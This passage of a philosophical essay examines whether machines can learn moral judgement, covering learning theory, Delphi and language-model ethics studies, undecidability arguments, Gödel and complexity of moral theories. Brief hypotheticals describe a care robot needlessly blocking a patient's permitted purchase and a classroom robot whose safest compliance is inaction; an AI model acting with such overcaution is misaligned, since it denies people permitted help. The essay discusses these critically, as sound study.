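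Some of what people share is biological. A small child already looks where an adult points and is upset by much of what upsets others. The rest comes from upbringing, which builds on these reactions. An adult who tells a child off conveys what was wrong with the act, by tone of voice or by asking "How would you feel if someone did that to you?", whereas a training label records only that the act was wrong, or perhaps how wrong it was.

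Graff returns to the care robot, whose patient is now on a strict gluten-free diet that he sometimes forgets. The robot learns from examples to step in when he tries to buy bread. Its trainers all understand that the point is to protect him from gluten, but the robot may only have learned to react to things shaped like bread. Both rules fit every training example. When a shop starts selling gluten-free loaves, the robot needlessly stops him from buying one.

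Image classifiers do make mistakes of this sort. Even a network that is very accurate on its training images can switch its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" after a change to the photograph that is too small to matter to a human viewer. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

Graff gives two reasons to expect that training on more data will work less well for ethics than it has for recognising images and producing text. The first is that a moral decision may depend on sounds, gestures and years of shared memories that no programmer can put into a training example, whereas a photograph contains all the information an image classifier uses. The second is that society changes in ways that past examples don't cover. Recreational drones, for instance, raised questions about privacy and nuisance that hardly came up before people owned them.

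Graff accepts that a network could in principle act as well as a good person, or better, but concludes that we couldn't know this in advance. When we decide whether to trust someone's judgement, we consider her record, her reasons and how she gives them, and when we correct her, we can usually tell whether she has understood. With a network we have only the record, and after retraining it we can't tell whether it has learned what we meant to teach or just a new mistake.

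This leaves open whether machines can learn moral verdicts. The answer depends largely on how much their way of generalising differs from ours, which we can investigate. An engineer who suspects that the robot has learned to recognise the shape of bread rather than gluten can test it on thousands of gluten-free loaves and bowls of barley soup before it meets a patient. Nobody can test a nurse that thoroughly. But the engineer can test only for confusions that someone has thought of, whereas a nurse is so much like us that we can rule out most of the strange ones without thinking of them.

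### How many examples it takes

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from data, has a counterpart to the problem of many continuations. The number of examples a learner needs is called the "sample complexity". Stenseke, who treats machine learning together with virtue ethics, lists learning as one source of the intractability that makes perfect moral machines impossible.

Suppose a learner considers *N* possible rules, one of which gives the right verdict in every case. It sees *m* examples with correct labels, drawn at random from the kinds of situation it will face later, and picks any rule that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong verdict in more than a fraction *ε* of situations. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − *ε*, so it fits all *m* with a probability below (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−*εm*</sup>. There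 are fewer than *N* bad rules. The chance that any of them survives is therefore less than *Ne*<sup>−*εm*</sup>, and to keep this chance below *δ* it is enough to have

*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

Suppose situations are described by twenty yes-or-no features, and an act is wrong exactly when certain features are present and certain others are absent. Each feature must be present, must be absent, or doesn't matter, so there are 3<sup>20</sup> rules of this form, or about 3.5 billion. To be 99% sure of an error rate of at most 5%, the learner needs only 532 examples. The number is small because the formula contains the logarithm of *N*, so squaring the number of rules less than doubles the number of examples.

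The learner could instead consider every possible rule, meaning any assignment of verdicts to the 1,048,576 descriptions that twenty yes-or-no features allow. Whatever examples it has seen, exactly half of the rules that fit them make a given unseen act wrong, and half make it right. The pupil is in the same position at 1000. If the true verdicts follow no pattern, the learner can only guess about unseen acts, and will be right about half the time. To get its error rate down to 5%, it must have seen about 90% of the descriptions, which takes about 2.4 million random examples if all descriptions are equally likely.

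A learner has to favour some ways of continuing a set of examples over others before it sees any data. People get this preference from their form of life. A machine needs a preference of its own, which may or may not be close enough to ours for it to continue the examples as we would.

One natural preference is for short programs. There are fewer than 2<sup>1001</sup> programs of up to a thousand bits, so if one of them gives the right verdicts, just under 14,000 examples are enough for the same guarantee. If the shortest correct program has a million bits, the formula gives about 14 million examples. McDowell may be right that no short code captures a good person's outlook, but on this calculation a longer code can still be learned, with proportionally more examples. The formula doesn't include the work of finding a program that fits the examples, and that work may be enormous.

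The guarantee also allows an error rate of 5%, so it doesn't cover the general case, and the errors may all fall in the cases that matter most. The robot described earlier learned "always keep the secret" because none of its ten thousand examples involved a hereditary illness. If one case in ten thousand involves such an illness, a random sample of that size will miss it about 37% of the time. The robot's rule would still be right in at least 99.99% of cases, so the formula would count it as a success. The guarantee also applies only if future situations come from the same source as the examples. Gluten-free bread and drones create situations that break this assumption, and adding more old examples doesn't fix the problem.

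Large networks have so many weights that they can memorise random labels, so a calculation like the one above gives almost no guarantee for them. Yet in practice they often do well on new examples from the same source. Something in their design or training must favour patterns that carry over, but nobody can fully explain what it is. We have to test how well this tendency suits ethics.

### Delphi and later language models

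The best-known early test was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released in 2021. Its makers took a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on people's judgements of everyday actions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang 2021) gives the example of helping a friend, which is usually good, but not if the friend wants help spreading fake news. Delphi could often judge such changes correctly in new situations, and did much better than language models without the extra training. But the paper also reports biases and inconsistencies.

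Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist, found an inconsistency in Delphi with three questions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*. Delphi's answers were against killing one person to save another, in favour of killing one to save 100, and against killing one to save 101. This is a clear example of a learner generalising from examples in a way that no human would, though three questions can't establish how common such errors were.

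Critics objected to the Delphi project itself as well as to its mistakes. They argued that a model trained on people's judgements can at best predict what those people tend to think, and that ethical inquiry is a social activity with no list of correct answers to check against. Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, since general-purpose language models have long been far more capable.

These newer models also weaken Graff's contrast between human teaching and bare labels. Their training text is full of reasons, excuses, reproaches and apologies. A user can ask a model to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view, or explain to it what it got wrong, and it will usually respond sensibly. These responses are still weaker evidence of understanding than they would be from a person. A model trained on what people write when they have understood a point can write the same thing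 without having understood it, and we have much less experience of judging from a model's responses how it is likely to fail.

Three studies from 2025 test the models in different ways. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the distinguished moral philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is impressive, but the ratings measure what readers think of the advice, and fluent, sympathetic writing may earn higher ratings than the judgement behind it deserves.

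In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would have had better results, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on how the question was worded. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from it. People showed no such tendency. The biases probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

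*MoReBench*, by Chiu and colleagues, assesses models' moral reasoning instead of their verdicts. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good answers to 1,000 scenarios should include or avoid. Neither a model's size nor its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well it did. The method suits a particularist because each scenario has its own list of criteria, so nobody needs a general code. But a model can only get credit for considerations the experts thought of, and it might mention all of them and still weigh them badly.

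All three studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the particular scores and biases may not apply to current systems.

### What agreement with people measures

None of these results refutes McDowell, who denied that rules in general moral terms capture what a good person knows. No one can read such rules off a trained network. But the results do undermine the inference that because no one can write the code, no machine can give the verdicts. The table argument did not show how to find a suitable program. Training does find programs that give sensible verdicts on a wide range of ordinary cases, and it does so without principles. For those cases, the lack of a code is much less of an obstacle than it seemed.

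It is unclear how far this extends beyond the tested cases. The flip between "do it" and "refrain" is especially worrying because only the wording changes, not the situation. A model that gives the right verdict for one wording and the wrong one for another has not fully learned the pattern, even if it scores well on a test that uses only the first wording.

The other uncertainty is whether the labels are correct. Tolmeijer points out that we can check an image classifier against the objective fact of whether a picture shows a giraffe, but philosophers disagree about whether objective moral facts exist, and even those who believe in them think they are harder to identify. Most tests therefore use human agreement instead. A network trained on the judgements of free citizens in a society that practised slavery, and tested on further judgements from the same people, could have labelled slavery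 acceptable in every case and scored 100%.

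## Whether some moral questions are undecidable

Training can find programs that nobody could write by hand, but it can't find one that answers an undecidable question correctly in every case, because no such program exists. Several writers argue that moral questions are undecidable, or at least that answering them sometimes requires answering an undecidable question.

### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which is called the halting problem. Some cases are easy. A program that adds two numbers stops, and a program whose only instruction is to start again doesn't. Other cases are as hard as research mathematics, because a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false.

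A short proof shows that no algorithm gets every case right. Suppose such an algorithm existed, and call it Checker. Given any program and any input, Checker outputs "stops" or "runs for ever" after a finite time, and is always right. We could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as input. Contrary runs Checker on that program, with the program's own text as the input. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

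When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Checker predicts that it will stop, and it stops if Checker predicts that it will run forever. Checker is wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist.

If a program eventually stops, we can find that out by running it and waiting. But if it never stops, we will wait forever without being able to conclude that it won't. A real checker must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

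We can work out what the program in the proof does, even though the checker can't. Suppose a real checker never gives a wrong answer. It can't answer the question about the version of Contrary built from it, so the program waits for an answer for ever and never stops. We could add this case to the checker, but the improved checker would have its own version of Contrary, and it couldn't answer the question about that one.

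### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything one might want to know about what programs do. Each program computes a function, which has no value for inputs on which the program never stops. Rice proved that if some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not its text. For example, an algorithm can easily decide whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines.

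A medical example shows how the proof works. Suppose an algorithm could determine, for any program, whether it would ever instruct a nurse to give a fatal dose. For any program B and any input, we could write a new program that runs B on that input, hides the output, and then prints an instruction to give a fatal dose. The new program would print the instruction if and only if B stops. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which would solve the halting problem.

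Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, wants computer science students to use the theorem to challenge exaggerated claims about automated content moderation or about verifying that AI systems are "aligned", because such guarantees can never be total. That is true of any tool meant to work on every program, but a guarantee about one particular program may still be possible. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, accepts that we can decide whether some AI systems comply with ethical norms on some inputs.

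Rice's theorem is about judging programs, but most moral questions are about what to do. For one of these to be undecidable, we need a case where the right act depends on what a program computes, as it did when the daughter sent software to collect her father's records.

### Four trolley cases

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, construct a situation like this from the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people to another. They argue against the hope that engineers could make autonomous weapons behave morally by programming the laws of war into them. They describe four cases in which it gets progressively harder to explain why a machine would fail to do the right thing.

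The argument that some moral questions are undecidable begins with a trolley heading for a group of children. You can switch it to another track, where it will severely injure some workmen. One option may be the lesser evil, but neither is simply right, so no agent could find a right one.

In the next case, the switch is already set to send the trolley safely onto a disused track. From a distance, you see a notorious villain at the switch, ready to direct the trolley at the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. In fact, she is about to renounce evil and let the trolley pass. You shouldn't shoot, but you can't know that, because her choice is free and the future isn't settled.

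In the third case, the villain is already pulling the lever, but rust has jammed the switch, so shooting her would again achieve nothing. This time the facts settle the outcome in advance, but you just don't know about the rust.

A human would do no better than a robot in any of these cases. One could also say it was reasonable to shoot, given what you knew. The last case is designed to rule out these excuses.

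After repairing the switch, the railway installs an automatic control system. The engineer who wrote its software turns out to be the villain, who now claims to have reformed. She delivers the system in person and hands over the source code. A robot detains her while it checks whether any sequence of input signals would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot should keep her in custody if such a sequence exists and release her otherwise. One of these options is definitely right, the robot has all the relevant information, and the software is deterministic. Yet Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always make the right choice, however long it runs.

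The proof turns every halting question into a question about the engineer. For any program B and its input, the engineer could write control software that counts the signals it has received and runs B for that many steps. If B has stopped by then, the software sends a train towards the workmen; otherwise it leaves the switch alone. For example, if B stops after exactly a million steps, a sequence of a million signals causes a disaster, but every shorter sequence is harmless. If B never stops, the software is safe however many signals it receives. The robot should therefore keep the engineer in custody if and only if B eventually stops, so an algorithm that always judged engineers correctly would solve the halting problem.

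Englert and colleagues deliberately make the control software in this construction fast. It always stops, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of signals. The engineer could truthfully promise that her software never gets stuck in a loop, but the robot would still have infinitely many possible sequences of signals to check. It can try them one after another, shortest first, which will eventually expose the software if it is malicious. But if the engineer is innocent, she may stay in custody forever, because the robot never runs out of sequences to try.

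### Whether a machine might never decide

Englert and colleagues argue that a machine can't always find the right answer. Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes a more worrying claim, that a machine may never reach any answer. Passamonti argues that an artificial agent can settle a moral question only by running an algorithm, and that because of the halting problem, it can't determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. In the paper's main example, a military drone must decide whether to attack a target protected by human shields. The drone might go on computing without ever choosing, whereas a human operator would always decide one way or the other. We can't build a "Moral Checking Machine" to detect this problem beforehand.

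This argument wrongly infers that nobody can predict whether the drone's program stops from the fact that no single procedure can predict this for every program. If the drone's program is a list of a thousand steps with no loops, it obviously stops. The network that Guarini trained on cases of killing and letting die also always stops, whatever its weights are, because it gives its verdict once it has processed the last phrase of a case. Ordinary feed-forward networks always stop too, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, because information passes through a fixed number of layers and the amount of work is therefore fixed.

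The same slip can occur in a definition. *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (Baek, 2018) defines a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine", and infers from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can tell that a good action is good. But an arbitrary Turing machine isn't a special kind of Turing machine. Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every program, but it allows a different algorithm for each program.

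Englert and colleagues worry that governments could exploit this confusion. If an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, the government responsible might call it a provably unavoidable exception. The proof doesn't support that claim, because it shows only that every checking program must fail on some cases. It doesn't show that the weapon's failure was one of them, or that a better program would have failed too.

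Some programs might run forever, but their designers can give them a time limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps, and a default output that its designers have approved in advance. Language models already have such a limit. A model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which may never come, so developers cut the text off after a fixed number of steps. Similarly, a drone could have ten seconds to choose, and hold its fire if it hasn't chosen by then.

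A time limit guarantees a decision, but the decision may be wrong. Suppose the robot guard has a week to check the engineer's software and finds nothing conclusive. If it releases her by default, the workmen may die, and if it keeps her in custody by default, it may imprison an innocent person for life. Designers have to choose between these risks beforehand, much as a legal system has to set a standard of evidence for holding a suspect.

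People also work with time limits and defaults. They stop deliberating because they are tired, have run out of time or feel they have thought enough, and then do whatever seems best. If a human operator who does this has settled the moral question, so has a drone that does the same. Passamonti concedes that not all moral decisions are incomputable. The remaining objection is that a machine will fail to find the right answer in some cases, which is also true of people.

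### How much of ethics is undecidable

If programs and their inputs can be of any length, and the right act can depend on what those programs would actually do, then the engineer's case proves that no procedure gives the right verdict in every situation. Unlike the argument from uncodifiability, this proof applies to every possible program for moral verdicts, but it depends on both assumptions.

The assumption about length matters because a table like the one for moral verdicts can decide any finite set of questions. If the control system accepts at most 20 bits of input, the robot can test all 1,048,576 possible inputs and be certain of its verdict. With 80 bits there are about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> inputs, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need two weeks. With a million bits, the number of inputs has about 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues similarly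 treat 2<sup>80</sup> steps as manageable and 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> as hopeless. Every real computer has a finite memory, so in practice the obstacle is the amount of work, not undecidability.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting the size of a machine only lets us check one machine at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware at once. This is a fair objection to seeking such a certificate, but the robot guard only has to check the system in front of it. The objection is stronger if the system can rewrite its own software, because each new version would need a new check.

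Restricting how people write programs may be more useful than restricting how large the programs are. Melo and colleagues emphasise that their undecidability result is about *arbitrary* AI systems. Engineers could instead start from a few components that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This still allows infinitely many programs, all of them safe. Melo and colleagues also suggest that if a system always stops, its other properties become decidable. This is true of the networks they discuss, whose inputs have a fixed size, but not in general. The engineer's software always stops, but the question about it is still undecidable because its inputs can be any length.

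The railway could also refuse any software that comes without a proof of safety, and Englert and colleagues recommend a rule like this for autonomous machines. A computer can check a given proof mechanically, so the robot would no longer have to find one itself. Some safe programs would be refused because nobody could prove them safe, but an honest engineer could usually avoid this by writing simpler software.

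It is hard to say how often undecidability would cause trouble without anyone intending it. Englert and colleagues admit that their case is artificial. They add that even a "typical" program is hard to define, because the proportion of programs with some feature can depend on how we write programs down.

The assumption that right acts depend on what programs would actually do is a moral one, and many people would reject it. They might think the right act depends on what the agent could reasonably find out. On this view, a robot that runs sensible checks for a week and acts on the results has done the right thing, even if the software later kills someone. Englert and colleagues would count the robot's action as a failure.

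Even if we accept both assumptions, the difficulty in the engineer's case comes from predicting what her software will do and has little to do with ethics. Hardly anyone would dispute the simple moral rule that she should stay in custody if her software can kill people and be released otherwise. We could get the same result about making tea by resolving to put the kettle on only if B eventually stops. Someone who weighed liberty against safety perfectly would still be unable to judge every engineer. And a hypothetical device that answered every halting question would not help us decide whether an old man's wish for secrecy matters more than his daughter's wish to know.

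Some ways of weighing values are provably decidable. Adding up and comparing amounts of pleasure for a fixed number of people, as Bentham proposed, needs only the arithmetic of real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any first-order statement in this arithmetic is true. Gumbau Mezquita explains that this arithmetic is too weak to define the whole numbers, so the self-referential constructions behind undecidability can't arise in it. Determining the amounts of pleasure may be much harder than adding them up.

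### Gödel's theorem and moral insight

Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better than the robot. If human thinking is a form of computation, the guard faces the same limit, because her way of judging engineers is also an algorithm. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human thinking can't be computation, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of the argument. Both arguments rely on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931.

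The theorems are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that if a formal system is consistent and includes a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Such a system also can't prove its own consistency. Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is not provable in the system". A proof of it within the system would lead to a contradiction, so if the system is consistent, the sentence is unprovable and therefore true.

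The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains how Lucas applies the theorem to the mind. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system. It can't produce that system's Gödel sentence, but a human can see that the sentence is true, so the human mind is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine would create a different machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas could repeat the argument.

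Some people extend this argument to ethics. Lucas himself, in a speech that Baek quotes, expected moral and political philosophy to change once people accepted that reasoning takes new forms "which we cannot anticipate but can recognise as cogent". The (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* reprints part of an essay by Elad Uzan, who argues that Gödel's result has deep consequences for ethics. Uzan imagines AI systems reasoning from fixed ethical axioms, such as the principle that we should maximise wellbeing, and asks whether there could be "true ethical propositions that no machine, no matter how advanced, can ever prove". The moral version of the argument is that any machine that works from moral axioms will miss some moral truth that a good person can see, so no machine can match a good person's judgement.

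Gödel's theorem shows that for each consistent system of the relevant kind, there is a truth that system can't prove, though another system may prove it easily. It doesn't show that there are truths no machine can prove. The logician Rachael Alvir makes this point about mathematics in Wolchover (2026), *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, and adds that Gödel made it himself in 1931.

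The truths that a moral system misses may also have little to do with morality. Suppose I promise to give ten pounds to charity if a certain Gödel sentence is true. The sentence is true, so I owe the money, but a system that can't prove the sentence can't work out that I owe it. The system misses what is technically a moral truth, even though it has all the rules about promises that it needs and lacks only some arithmetic. Gödel's proof gives no reason to think that an unprovable sentence would be about loyalty or mercy.

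The standard reply to Lucas is that Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can often prove that too. To do better than the machine, we have to know that the system is consistent. If we are formal systems ourselves, Gödel's second theorem implies that we can't prove our own consistency. This reply is particularly strong in ethics, because people's moral beliefs often conflict, and reflective equilibrium is largely a method for removing the conflicts.

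Lucas answers that our inconsistencies are mistakes, not settled policy. When we notice that two beliefs contradict each other, we give one up, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert everything, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. But a machine could also revise its beliefs when it finds a conflict, or use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. And even an unnoticed contradiction in our beliefs would undermine Lucas's argument.

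Paul Benacerraf added that we can write down a system's Gödel sentence only if we understand the system well enough. The formal system that corresponds to a human mind, if there is one, may be far too complicated for this. C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" to point out that people seem to be limited in a similar way to formal systems. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting the sentence, so it is true, but only other people can assert it consistently.

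Another reply, from Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, is that a computer could reproduce the process by which a human sees that a Gödel sentence is true, even if that process is nothing like a formal proof of the sentence. Similarly, a program that modelled a good person's brain might reproduce their insight that an act is cruel without deriving it from moral axioms. Incompleteness limits what follows from a given set of axioms, and the program's judgments about cruelty don't have to follow from any.

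Byers and Schleifer argue more loosely in *Mathematics, Morality & Machines* that neither mathematics nor morality can be mechanised, because both involve conflict and paradox, and algorithms work only where everything is consistent. But a program can follow consistent instructions for handling inconsistent material, as Horty's default logic does when reasons conflict. Byers and Schleifer were also convinced, wrongly it now seems, that programmers would never get computers to match human ability with language.

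According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019), most philosophers and logicians don't find Lucas's and Penrose's versions of the Gödelian argument fully convincing, though they disagree about what is wrong with them. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) rejects both versions and concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind isn't a machine.

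Even if Lucas were right, it wouldn't follow that a human guard could always judge the engineer correctly. Lucas claims only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. Seeing that one carefully constructed sentence is true is much easier than telling, for every program anyone could write, whether it will ever do harm. Programmers regularly fail to predict what their own software will do, so there is little reason to think people can judge every possible program.

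## How much computation moral theories demand

Few moral questions depend on what an arbitrary program would do, so the halting problem doesn't affect most of ethics. But even when an algorithm can answer a question, it may take too long. A charity that has to decide by Friday can't use a procedure that needs a thousand years to find the best decision. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Stenseke applies it to the main moral theories and finds that most of the problems they pose are intractable.

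### Thirty aid projects

Stenseke's salad bar example has a moral counterpart. Suppose a charity can fund any of thirty projects in a district. A clinic does more good if there is a road to it, and two wells may drain the same groundwater, so the benefit of a combination isn't the sum of the separate benefits. The charity's director can work out the total benefit of any one combination in a second, but checking all 2<sup>30</sup> combinations would take 34 years, as with the thirty salad ingredients.

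If the projects didn't interact, the director could look at each one once and fund it if it does more good than harm. If they did interact but she could fund at most two, she would have 465 options to compare. The number of options becomes unmanageable when she can combine any number of interacting projects. It grows further if the order matters too, perhaps because a road built first can be used to carry bricks for the clinic.

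| Projects | Looked at singly | Groups of one or two | Groups of any size | Groups of any size, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9.9 million |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1.07 billion | 7.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 60 | 60 | 1,830 | 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>82</sup> |

Evaluating projects singly or in pairs is tractable, because doubling the number of projects at most roughly quadruples the work. If the charity considers groups of any size, each extra project doubles the work. A computer that checked a billion groups per second would get through every group of thirty projects in about a second, but sixty projects, as many as the care robot's relatives and friends, would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for sixty items at this speed, which is a slip.) Ninety projects would take about 39 billion years. A computer a thousand times faster would let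 the charity consider only ten more projects in the same time.

If the benefits can follow any pattern, a director has to check every combination of projects, because the one she skips might be the best. But real benefits usually have some structure. If projects affect each other only in pairs, then 30 separate benefits and 435 interactions determine every total, and a clever method might use those 465 numbers to find the best combination without checking them all. Nobody has found a method that is fast for every such set of numbers, and there is good reason to think nobody will.

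### What makes a problem NP-hard

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which computer scientists treat as tractable. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where, if the answer is yes, there is a proof you can check quickly. For example, "Is there a combination of projects worth at least 1,000?" is in NP, because you can check a proposed combination by adding up a few hundred numbers. Finding such a combination may be much harder than checking one.

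A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us fast methods for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove this is to translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. One such problem is to find the largest group of people in which nobody quarrels, given a list of which pairs do. In the translation, each person becomes an aid project that adds 1 to the total value, and each quarrel becomes a clash that subtracts 2 if both projects are chosen. The best combination can't contain a clash, because dropping one of the two projects would lose 1 and regain at least 2. So the best combination corresponds to the largest group without quarrels. A fast method for choosing aid projects would therefore also solve the quarrel problem quickly, and through that every problem in NP.

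Some problems seem to be harder still. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. EXPTIME is the class of questions that it can answer in time that grows at most exponentially with a fixed power of that length. PSPACE includes all of NP, and EXPTIME includes all of PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

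### What consequentialism asks for

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on its outcomes. Stenseke starts with the easiest version of their task by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the value of any action's outcome. A simple program then needs about 5*n* + 3 steps to choose the best of *n* actions. If it must consult the oracle separately about pleasure, fairness and trust, it makes 3*n* calls instead of *n*. Comparing outcomes therefore takes little computation as long as the agent performs only one action and already knows the value of each possible action's outcome.

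Planning is harder. In a standard version of the problem, a situation is a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action requires some facts to hold and changes others. The task is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal. Bylander proved in the 1990s that this is PSPACE-complete. Forty facts allow about a trillion different situations, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Following such a plan takes little memory, because the computer stores only the current situation, but it can take a very long time.

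Without an oracle, the agent also has to predict what its actions will cause. Stenseke models this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it directly affects. The example is a trolley problem with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether somebody pulls the lever, and whether the trolley is heading for five people. A full probability table for these variables needs 255 numbers, but the network needs only 22 because it stores just the probability of each event given its direct causes.

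The network saves space, but using it can still take a lot of computation. To find the probability that the trolley will hit the five, a program may have to add up the probabilities of a huge number of combinations of other events. This is NP-hard for networks in general. Finding the most probable explanation of what the agent has observed is also hard, and its yes-or-no version is NP-complete. Even approximating the answer to either problem is NP-hard in general. But networks of some shapes need far less computation. If thirty yes-or-no events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, about 120 steps are enough.

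The agent may also be unable to see everything that matters. Suppose a care robot can't tell whether an old man is confused or only tired. Each day it can ask him questions, which gives it some evidence but annoys him, or it can call a doctor. A complete plan has to include an action for every series of observations the robot might make. With two possible observations a day, there are over a million such series by the twentieth day. Finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If there is no final step, the problem is undecidable, even though it doesn't require the robot to analyze a program. But if later benefits count for less by a fixed proportion each day, the robot can get as close to the best plan as it likes by ignoring the sufficiently distant future.

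One of Stenseke's examples is hard even to approximate. A kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and the manager has to decide who watches whom. While nobody is watching a child, the child may move on to new mischief, so the manager's information goes out of date. The general form of this problem, called the restless bandit problem, is PSPACE-hard. Determining whether the best possible policy achieves anything at all is equally hard. A method that guaranteed even one per cent of the best result would answer that question, so no such method can be fast unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved quickly.

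### What following rules asks for

Deontological theories judge acts by whether they comply with duties or rules, which sometimes takes much less computation than applying a utilitarian standard. Stenseke cites a 2020 analysis of action plans by Lindner and colleagues, who found that a program can check whether a plan is permissible by simple deontological standards in time proportional to the plan's length, while the same check by a utilitarian standard is PSPACE-complete. For principles about avoiding harm, the check is co-NP-complete, which means that a "no" answer always has a proof that can be checked quickly, but a "yes" answer may not.

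In the extreme case, the machine only has to look up a stored response for each situation. But it must first recognise which situation it is in, and the stored response must be right every time that situation occurs. The rule "Do not harm others" is manageable for a self-driving car, for which it mostly means avoiding collisions. A robot in a classroom could harm children in countless ways that the rule doesn't help it recognise, so the safest way for it to obey would be to do nothing.

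Some moral rules specify how to test whether an action is permissible. In the simplest form of the Golden Rule, an agent checks whether each available action would violate its own preferences if someone else did it. With 10 actions and 20 preferences, that takes 200 checks. Under this rule, however, a judge who hates the thought of prison could never send anyone there. If the agent instead considers the preferences of everyone affected, the same 10 actions require 200,000 checks for a thousand people with 20 preferences each. A computer can do this almost instantly if it already has a record of those preferences.

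The computation grows much faster if a rule depends on how other people will respond. Suppose a moral agent should follow the rule that would be best for everyone, so long as nobody has an incentive to break it. Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the agent needs to find the best equilibrium. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, but finding one is hard even with two players. The problem is PPAD-complete, where PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that getting close to that benefit is also hard.

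A correlated equilibrium, in which the players respond to a shared signal, is easier to compute. Drivers who obey a traffic light are in one, because nobody gains by driving through a red light into the crossing traffic. An algorithm can find some correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players, although finding the best one is often NP-hard. Stenseke suggests that it may be easier to design situations in which people's incentives lead to a good result than to compute good behaviour in whatever situation arises. For example, if one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each can be sure of getting at least half by their own standards, and neither has to work out what the other is thinking.

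The computation needed to work out what others are thinking grows quickly with the depth of reasoning. If an agent considers four models of another agent, each of which considers four models in turn, and so on for four levels, it has 256 planning problems to solve, each as hard as the care robot's. People don't seem to reason that deeply. Camerer and colleagues fitted a model to data from many games and estimated that players reason about 1.5 levels deep on average.

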